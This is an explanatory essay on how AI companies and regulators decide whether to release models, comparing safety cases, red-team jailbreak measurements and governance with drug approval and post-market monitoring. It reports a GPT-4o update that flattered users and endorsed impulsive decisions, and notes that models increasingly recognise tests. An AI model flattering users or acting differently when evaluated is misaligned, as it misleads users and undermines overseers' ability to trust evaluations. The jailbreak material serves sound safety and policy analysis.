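There is good evidence for this reply. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any dangerous request. For biological misuse, the time rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports these times and attributes such gains to engineering effort, because a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. The cost of a jailbreak also varies widely between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models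 for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reply has limits. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of that report, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating them against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert time needed. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards withstood FAR.AI's test, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that someone else got the model to help with cyberattacks. Companies also can't rely on fixing safeguards or banning users when a model's weights are open, because people run those models on their own machines.

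Repairing a safeguard can also make it worse for ordinary users. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attackers' success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the new detector also raised false alarms on up to 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, compared with 1.1% before. The test used the attack pages in their original form, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new detector. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it meets. The idea is sensible, but a fair test has to let the attackers keep learning too.

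The useful measure of a safeguard is how much effort an attacker needs to get past it, and how long that stays true. A release decision then requires a way to estimate risk from the hours of effort needed.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a developer's model could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The novice has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer has to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds less expected harm than a threshold *T*.

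The developer has experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Each member of a red team then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled. An answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives). The red team may use anything an attacker could, including jailbreaks posted online. Its members earn bonuses and should own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer not to find a reason to delay a release.

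Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their work, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned one. It sets the size of the penalty by separately testing how hard it is to open a new account. The developer also repairs the safeguards during the test as it would after release, by training on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Apart from those repairs, it does not train on the red team's requests, so the safeguards do not become tailored to these attackers.

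Two further curves turn the hours into risk. The time-cost curve, *p*(*t*), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time *t* on it. The willingness-to-pay distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how long attackers are prepared to work. With *a* attempts a year and damage *D* from each success, the expected yearly harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference is the model's uplift, which must stay below *T*.

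Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time-cost curve. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model. If the red team's results show that getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*(protected, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unprotected, after *r*/*Q* days).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will have given up by then.

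In this example, a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, an assumption taken from Clymer and colleagues. The daily repairs also come from them, and the seven hours come from Davies. The other numbers are invented. An attempt needs 90 answers, so at three a day it takes 30 days without safeguards. Five people a year try, anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. Without the model, the work takes 180 days and only 0.5% of attackers would persist that long, which gives 2.5 expected deaths a year. The developer sets *T* at 10 extra deaths a year.

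| Safeguards | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20% | 100 | 97.5 |
| Universal jailbreak takes 7 hours to find and is never repaired | 31 | 19% | 95 | 92.5 |
| The same, but daily repairs mean finding a new one each day | 56 | 10% | 50 | 47.5 |
| Each day's answers cost three more days of searching | 120 | 2% | 10 | 7.5 |

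Only the last row passes. Seven hours is much better than ten minutes, but on its own it adds only one day to a month's work. Daily repairs help much more because the attacker has to spend the seven hours again after each repair (30 × 7 is 210 hours, or about 26 working days). A company that reports only the time to the first jailbreak therefore leaves out how long the jailbreak keeps working, which is the more important number.

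#### Acting before the risk reaches the threshold

Clymer and colleagues add three rules. The developer may release the model only if its estimated risk is below *T*. It must keep the red team working after release. If the estimate is on course to exceed *T*, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month, before the risk reaches *T*.

To test whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that nobody can repair. With the paper's example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass *T* because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the problem.

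#### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model has highly uncertain inputs and that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose values cautious enough to make up for this. That is harder for some assumptions than others.

The share of attackers who persist is probably the hardest input to justify. In the invented example, the protected model passes if 2% of attackers are willing to work for 120 days. If 3% are, the model adds 12.5 deaths a year and fails. No survey of would-be attackers can distinguish 2% from 3%, so the experts who supply the number effectively decide whether the model is released.

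The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak does not change how many people try. News of a working method could well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the risk would then pass *T* in less than three months. Allowing two months to notice the jailbreak is also optimistic if an attacker keeps the method secret.

A related problem is that the case compares individuals, requiring each red-teamer to be more skilled, on average, than a single novice. But a novice can use a method published by someone far more skilled, and in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together did better than any one of them. Letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks covers methods already in circulation, but not those that skilled outsiders find later.

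The scheme works because the imagined attack takes weeks. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open problem, and some cyberattacks could be over before a developer with a month to respond had acted. For those, the safeguards have to work from the start, or the company has to give access only to people it has vetted.

The paper argues that testers can take a model's behaviour at face value partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. That evidence is weaker now that models recognise tests far more often. This matters less for a jailbreak test than for a test of the model's own conduct, but a developer writing the case today would need new evidence that the model refuses real attackers at least as readily as it refuses the red team.

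Even with these weaknesses, the safety case is clearly better than a bare statement that red-teamers found nothing serious. To write one, the developer must state who the attacker is, how much harder the safeguards make the attack, and how quickly the developer must act. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the safety case as one of several approaches. It is best suited to slow attacks through a model that the developer hosts itself.

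### The drug methods under attack

The **zero-event bound** is the first statistical tool to fail when attackers adapt. Before its release, Claude Fable 5 went through a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. According to SC World, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt should be below 0.003%. But that bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind, and attackers change their next attempt based on what the last one revealed.

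Counting hours instead of attempts is somewhat better. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, 1,000 hours of testing without finding one would put the rate below 3 per 1,000 hours. Outsiders might easily spend 10,000 hours on a popular model in its first weeks, so they could still find up to 30, and a single published one is enough to defeat the safeguards. To be 95% confident of at least a 95% chance that nobody finds one in 10,000 hours, the company would need about 585,000 hours of testing without a discovery, which is more than any red team can do. The bound still works for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as bad advice to ordinary users.

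A **rule-out margin** can still work against attackers who adapt if the company applies it to the time needed to break the safeguards. Comparing a new model's failure rate with its predecessor's on an old list of attacks shows little, because the list contains only past methods. The company could instead require that a break take at least a stated number of hours, and compare the lower end of the confidence interval with that number. In 1,000 hours, the same bug bounty found two jailbreaks that worked for a specific task, or one per 500 hours. With so few discoveries, the 95% lower bound is only about 159 hours, so the safeguards would pass a requirement of 100 hours but fail one of 200. The result applies only to attackers about as skilled as the participants, and only until somebody publishes a method or builds a better tool.

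The **interim boundary** still guards against lucky passes by limiting retests, but it is not enough to test safeguards against attackers who adapt. Each retest needs fresh red-team effort as well as fresh prompts, because a sealed list of prompts can't be adapted to the new safeguards.

However, a boundary that requires several cases is too slow to serve as an alarm. In the rotavirus trial, the main boundary for harm required at least six bowel blockages because infants sometimes get them without any vaccine. A universal jailbreak that works repeatedly is not a coincidence, so finding one is enough reason to act.

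The company has to check that a reported jailbreak is real. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that an automated grader's chance of raising a false alarm grows with repeated attempts, just as an attacker's chance of success does. If the grader wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts, it has a 98% chance of reporting at least one false success in 400 failed attempts. Claims made by people can also be disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that the company said it was not a real one.

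Repeating a reported attack largely shows whether it works reliably. Suppose the company tries each attack five times and treats it as reliable if it works at least three times. An attack that works 90% of the time will meet that standard 99% of the time, while one that works 1% of the time will almost never meet it. The company still needs to fix the weakness behind the unreliable attack, since a patient attacker can try it 90 times, but the fix is less urgent.

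A company can approve a set of safeguards only for a limited time and only against the attacks known when it approves them. It also has to decide beforehand what would end the approval early. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak in cybersecurity. Whether or not the government was right, the tests before release had not settled whether the safeguards were adequate.

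### Drugs whose targets evolve

Medical approvals can also go out of date. Most drugs act on the human body, which hardly changes over decades, but antibiotics and influenza vaccines act on bacteria and viruses that evolve in response to treatment or immunity. Antibiotics and vaccines are therefore a closer parallel to a model's safeguards, which attackers adapt to.

When a patient has a bacterial infection, a laboratory can measure the lowest concentration of an antibiotic that stops the bacteria from growing. It compares the result with a breakpoint, the concentration that separates bacteria the drug should treat from those it may not. Standards bodies revise breakpoints as resistance spreads and as they learn more about dosing. In 2010 the main American body lowered the breakpoint for the antibiotic meropenem from 4 micrograms per millilitre to 1 for a large family of gut bacteria. A strain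 that needed 2 micrograms per millilitre to stop it growing had counted as treatable before the change but no longer did.

Meropenem stayed on the market with its approval unchanged, but doctors had a new rule for when to rely on it. An AI company could treat its safeguards the same way. If the time needed to jailbreak the model falls below a stated number of hours, the company might keep selling it for most uses but limit access to its most dangerous abilities to people it has vetted.

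Changing a standard does little until people apply it. For years, the FDA wrote breakpoints into each drug's label and was slow to update them, and some laboratories kept using the old ones long after experts had changed them. A 2016 law let the agency recognise new breakpoints on a website and required it to review the standards at least every six months. If a company could change a safety threshold only by rewriting its entire policy, the threshold would also be slow to update.

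Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, much as attackers share jailbreaks, so a strain can acquire a defence without evolving it. Doctors slow resistance by holding the newest antibiotics in reserve, but a company can hardly protect its safeguards by using them less. It can keep their details private, but Nasr and colleagues found that people broke defences even without being told that a defence was present.

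Influenza vaccines are an example of how a regulator can approve frequent changes. Twice a year, once for each hemisphere, the World Health Organization reviews the circulating strains and recommends which ones the next vaccines should contain. Manufacturers then swap in the new strains. American regulators do not ask for a new pivotal trial each time, because the manufacturing process stays the same and has a long safety record.

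The forecast sometimes fails because the virus keeps changing during the roughly six months manufacturers need to make the vaccine. In the winter of 2014–15, most of the circulating viruses of the dominant type had drifted from the strain in the vaccine, and vaccination cut Americans' risk of a doctor's visit for influenza by only about 19%. In well-matched years, it usually cuts that risk by 40% to 60%.

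An AI company can repair a classifier in a day, much faster than a vaccine maker can update a vaccine, but its opponents also adapt faster. Viruses change by chance, whereas attackers can deliberately test a method on the repaired model within minutes. Protection therefore depends on how quickly the company can make a repair compared with how quickly attackers can find another method that works.

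The vaccine routine suits updates that leave most of the product unchanged. A company could seek approval once for its repair process and the tests each repair must pass, then update a classifier to cover new attacks without a full review. Retraining the model is closer to making a new vaccine, so it would still need the full set of tests.

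## Writing the decision rule and choosing who applies it

Once a company has its test results, it has more choices than releasing the model or withholding it.

| Release decision | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The tests rule out the dangerous ability | Mistakes reach everyone at once |
| Some abilities blocked | The danger lies in a few subjects that classifiers can recognise | Honest experts lose useful help, and a jailbreak restores the ability |
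| Vetted users only | The ability is valuable to people the company can check | Attackers may lie in their applications or steal an account |
| Small staged release | The worry is odd behaviour that ordinary use would reveal | The first users may include no attackers |
| Delay | A particular test or repair could change the answer | Without a named test or repair, nothing ends the delay |
| No release | No available safeguard brings the risk low enough | The company may still use the model internally |

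A staged release reveals accidents better than attacks. Suppose a company gives a model to 100,000 people for two weeks. A fault that affects 1 user in 1,000 will turn up about 100 times. But if 1 user in 50,000 is a skilled attacker, there is a 14% chance that the group contains none. An attacker in the group can also keep a discovery secret until the full release.

### One model on two sets of terms

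A company can also make different decisions for different users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same split for the next version. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic first gave access to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It released the first public version, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that was less than three months after the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this kind.

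The public loses little on most work from the split between Fable and Mythos. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For the earlier Fable 5, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that an older model could take over when a question was blocked, which Anthropic said happened in under 5% of sessions. The restrictions mainly affect biologists and security engineers who have not been vetted.

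Vetting is then another safeguard that the company needs to test. It could have a red team submit 60 false applications. If staff reject all 60, the rule of three puts the acceptance rate for similar applications below 5%. The company also needs to watch how approved users use the model. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, but some security customers who were already exempt from data retention may keep that exemption for now. Anthropic therefore has less data to examine afterwards for these customers, even though their safeguards are looser.

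A company can also change which exchanges a version blocks. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A change like that is a new release decision even if the model stays the same, so the company should test the new setting before it takes effect.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is invented, but most of its numbers come from the worked examples in earlier sections. The company fixes all the numbers before the first deciding test and applies them to one frozen version of the model.

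| Test | Pass | Grey zone | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks completed, out of 400 | 152 or fewer | 153 to 191 | 192 or more |
| Novices' success with the model, as a multiple of their success without it | 95% interval entirely below 2.8 | Interval includes 2.8 | Interval entirely above 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks for a specific dangerous task, found in 1,000 red-team hours | 4 or fewer | 5 to 10 | 11 or more, or any universal jailbreak |
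| Harmful answers to 2,000 sealed requests | 9 or fewer | 10 to 29 | 30 or more |
| Rate of serious misbehaviour in replayed real tasks, divided by the previous model's rate | 95% interval entirely below 1.3 | Interval includes 1.3 | Interval entirely above 1.3 |
| Written concerns from expert testers | None unresolved | A concern that no test covers | A concern that a follow-up test confirms |

The limits for jailbreaks come from a requirement that attackers need an average of at least 100 hours to find one. With four discoveries in 1,000 hours, the 95% lower bound on that average is about 109 hours, and with five it drops to about 95. With eleven, the measured average itself is below 100 hours.

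#### Combining the results

The company does not add the results into a single score, because a model that behaves well in ordinary use is no less able to help with a weapon. It combines them in three steps:

1. If either of the first two tests is in the grey zone or fails, the company treats the model as having the dangerous ability.
2. A model with the dangerous ability may go to the public, with that ability blocked, only if its safeguards pass the jailbreak test. If the safeguards are in the grey zone, only vetted users may have it. If they fail, nobody outside the company may.
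3. The last three tests apply to every release. A result in the grey zone delays the release until the company has repaired the model and retested it, or has run a test that settles the concern. A failure also requires an independent reviewer to agree that the company has found the cause.

The grey zone keeps the rule from blocking too many good models. A good model that passes each of six independent tests 90% of the time will fall short on at least one 47% of the time. Under the specimen rule, many of these near misses lead to a restricted release or a short delay.

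Anthropic (2026) used a similar approach in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a formal argument about such risks only for models above the threshold.

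#### Overriding the rule

No rule written in advance covers everything, so somebody needs the power to depart from it. In the specimen, the chief executive may choose a more cautious option than the rule gives, but needs the consent of a board committee to choose a less cautious one. The committee's members must have no bonus or shares that depend on the launch.

When the company overrides the rule in either direction, it records the result it is setting aside, the reason, the evidence, the names of those who decided and any dissent. It also records a prediction, such as "fewer than five confirmed cases of misuse in three months", so that people can check later whether the override was wise. A less cautious override expires after those three months unless the committee renews it. Recording more cautious overrides is also important, because there is otherwise little evidence of false blocks.

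A serious objection to fixing so much beforehand is that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or prove too strict. Anthropic made this argument in October 2024, when it dropped two requirements from its first policy. The policy had named its tests in advance and required a safety buffer, so that the company would detect a dangerous ability before models had grown six times larger in effective computing power. Anthropic also argued that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be, and admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish it.

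These are good reasons to avoid writing test scores into a policy that lasts for years, but weaker reasons against setting them for a single release a few weeks before the deciding tests. The company can then write a better rule for the next model, as long as it does not change this one after seeing the results.

### The rule applied to an invented model

Suppose a model gets the following results.

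| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks | 171 of 400 | Grey zone |
| Novices' success | 1.9 times (interval 1.2 to 3.0) | Grey zone |
| Jailbreaks | 7 in 1,000 hours, none universal | Grey zone |
| Harmful answers | 6 of 2,000 | Pass |
| Misbehaviour | 1.05 times the previous model's rate (interval 0.88 to 1.25) | Pass |
| Testers' concerns | One tester reports that the model drops its medical warnings when a user claims to be a doctor | Grey zone |

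The model has not failed any test, and a company without a rule could truthfully announce this and release it. Under the sample rule, the company has to treat the model as dangerous. It must first address the tester's concern, and can then offer the model only to vetted users.

Staff write 300 conversations in which a user falsely claims to be a doctor. The new model drops its warnings in 36 of them and the previous model in 12. The new model's rate is 3 times as high, with an interval from about 1.6 to nearly 6, so the follow-up test confirms the concern. The company finds that a change to the training rewards caused the problem, and an independent reviewer agrees. The company then retrains the model.

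The retrained model is a new version, so it goes through all the tests again. This time staff use 3,000 conversations, because the earlier 300 were enough to reveal a large problem but far too few to show that it had gone. The new model drops its warnings in 118 conversations, compared with 120 for the previous one. The upper end of the interval is just under 1.3, which resolves the concern.

If the other results stay about the same, the company may now release the model to vetted users. To release it to the public, the company must strengthen the safeguards and commission a new 1,000-hour round of red-teaming. It cannot extend the first round until the average looks good enough, because that would amount to repeatedly checking a trial's results. If the new round finds three jailbreaks and no universal one, the company may release the model to the public with its dangerous abilities blocked.

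### When good numbers outweighed unease

OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o shows what can happen when testers' concerns have no formal role in the decision rule. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April, made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in tone, but none had named sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the good test and trial results.

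The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on users' approval. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also measured whether people liked the model, so it was unlikely to show that the model was pleasing them too much.

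OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add a test for sycophancy and offer an early trial to users willing to give feedback.

Giving every uneasy tester a veto would block good models too often. If each of 20 testers has a 5% chance of disliking a good model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will object. So under the specimen rule, an objection triggers a test and a delay instead of an automatic block. Unlike a general instruction to weigh all the evidence, the rule also requires someone to work out what "slightly off" means.

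OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the update, because it covers only severe harms and leaves persuasion to other policies. A company therefore needs a decision rule for its ordinary updates as well as for models near a catastrophic threshold.

### Who makes the decision

The people who apply a rule can matter as much as its contents. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final release decision.

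| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | The company's own experts | The agency's reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior agency official |
| Role of the board | May reverse the decision, which its safety committee can review | Hears afterwards, but must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The applicant's board has no say |
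| Outside reviewers | When the company thinks a release needs them | Compulsory in narrow circumstances | Advisory committees, whose votes do not bind the agency |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles disagreements. The group gives the chief executive expert advice but cannot hold up a launch. Under OpenAI's framework it cannot "filibuster", so the leaders can decide without it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them.

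Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close relationships with anyone there.

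These are good protections for the reviewers' independence, but the timing weakens them. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish their comments, but the executives have already decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's review. It must commission one without being asked only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Because the reports do not come out with each model, even a critical review may arrive after the release it would have influenced.

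A dispute about Mythos 5.2 shows how much the outcome depends on who interprets the rule. One way to cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that finding. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. He thinks the company's threshold decisions are "a function of vibes" but usually good.

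Under Anthropic's definition, that estimate does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. The company had clarified in April that the threshold refers to progress in the abilities of AI models, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This may be reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both apply the policy and propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

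A drug company cannot choose the officials who judge its application or redefine success once the trial is over. But the FDA's leaders can still overrule its own reviewers. In 2016, reviewers opposed approving eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because the main evidence came from a study of 12 boys. Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug centre, approved it anyway. A senior reviewer appealed, and Robert Califf, then the commissioner, let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency later published the memos from both sides, so outsiders could see who had overruled whom and why. An AI company could publish the memos behind its own release decisions without any new law.

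### Should a regulator approve models?

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a public authority has examined the evidence and approved the sale. The main argument for applying this to AI is that a company could not release a model if its tests provided only weak evidence, whereas it can if it makes the decision itself. The regulator can also take into account harm to outsiders that the company would not pay for.

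Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that a simple copy of the drug system would suit frontier AI badly, for several reasons:

- A drug is a fixed product, but developers can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or build it into other software.
- For some harms from AI, nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
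- The risk can spread beyond the people who use the product.
- Different companies may train a model, adapt it and sell it, which makes it unclear who should apply for approval.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They expect that experience with lighter rules and better tests could solve some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, proposes a more detailed design. Only the largest projects would need approval, once before large-scale training and again before release. The earlier approval addresses a weakness in drug-style regulation, which controls sales and would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Salvador also lists difficulties, including secret releases, unreliable tests, deciding what counts as ready, and keeping safe models out of a slow process.

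The speed of review is a large practical problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a six-month review of the first, at the short end of the FDA's range, would still have been under way when the third came out. A regulator could treat small changes the way the FDA treats new influenza strains and review only large ones in full. But it would need staff who could tell the two apart, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

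*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check a company's safety claims, but not that they approve releases. The audits would have four AI assurance levels, ranging from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous verification with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

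The levels would let a reader see how thoroughly somebody had checked a claim, which today's system cards seldom make clear. Auditors could work faster than a licensing agency because they would not have to decide whether the public should accept the risk. For the same reason, an audit cannot stop a release unless a law, an insurer or a customer makes the release depend on it. Whoever pays the auditors may influence them, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

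The American government has already blocked a model, even though it had no approval system. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by shutting out every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls. The government later relented, and Moon's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that access would return from 1 July.

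In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the evidence of a narrow jailbreak and complained that the government's letter gave no details. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. A formal approval step would have required the government to object then, with reasons, instead of three days after the launch.

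### What the law requires now

No American law in force requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. GovAI notes that the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the main laws in California, New York and Europe. This helps explain why those laws let companies set so much of the standard themselves.

The strictest wording is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must define in advance what makes each systemic risk acceptable, and include a safety margin that allows for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

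The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company still decides what is acceptable, but it must send its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law and to restrict their models.

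California's SB 53 leaves the company more freedom. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews its safeguards before deciding on a release. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no maximum risk, so a company can comply by following a lax framework.

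New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the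 wording about state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from orders like the one in June, which gave Anthropic no details of the concern. It would also reverse the burden of proof that drug companies face. The FDA can refuse a drug for inadequate evidence of safety, but under this bill the government would have to prove that the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. The maker of the invented model above, which had three of its six results in the grey zone for dangerous ability and safeguards, could almost certainly release it. A company that had tested less would be even harder to stop, because the government would have less evidence to bring to court.

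## Monitoring after release and withdrawing a model

Some dangers appear only once a product is in general use, however strict the rule for releasing it. Drug regulators expect to miss rare harms before approval, so they have several ways of finding them afterwards.

### Finding harm in a drug already on sale

The oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator that they suspect a drug caused a reaction. In the United States, a company that hears of a serious reaction missing from the drug's label must report it within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause. The FDA receives around two million reports a year. Analysts search them for reactions that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports, a method called disproportionality analysis.

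Suppose the database contains these reports for a new drug:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the reports for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore

(20/1,000) / (5,000/1,000,000) = 4.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule, which is to investigate when there are at least three reports, a ratio of 2 or more, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the pattern) of 4 or more. Here the statistic is about 42, so someone should read the 20 reports.

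A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the table would look the same whether 10,000 or 10 million people had taken it. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies make this mistake. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the drug causes nausea and 2,000 reports of it arrive, liver failure accounts for 20 of 3,000 reports. The ratio drops to 1.3 and the signal disappears, although just as many patients have liver failure.

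Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 333 cases. But the rate varies too much for analysts to simply multiply reports by a fixed number. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. One Australian centre reported about 72% of its severe skin reactions.

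Spontaneous reports are particularly bad at revealing a rise in a common illness. When an elderly patient taking a painkiller has a heart attack, few doctors suspect the drug. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm without waiting for reports. Insurers and health systems that take part in the system, called Sentinel, keep their own records of prescriptions and diagnoses. The FDA sends them a program to run on those records, and they send back totals. The records include patients who took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can calculate how often a reaction occurs and compare it with the rate among similar patients on another drug. Sentinel's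 pilot helped find the small excess of bowel blockages with RotaTeq that had not shown up in a trial of about 70,000 infants.

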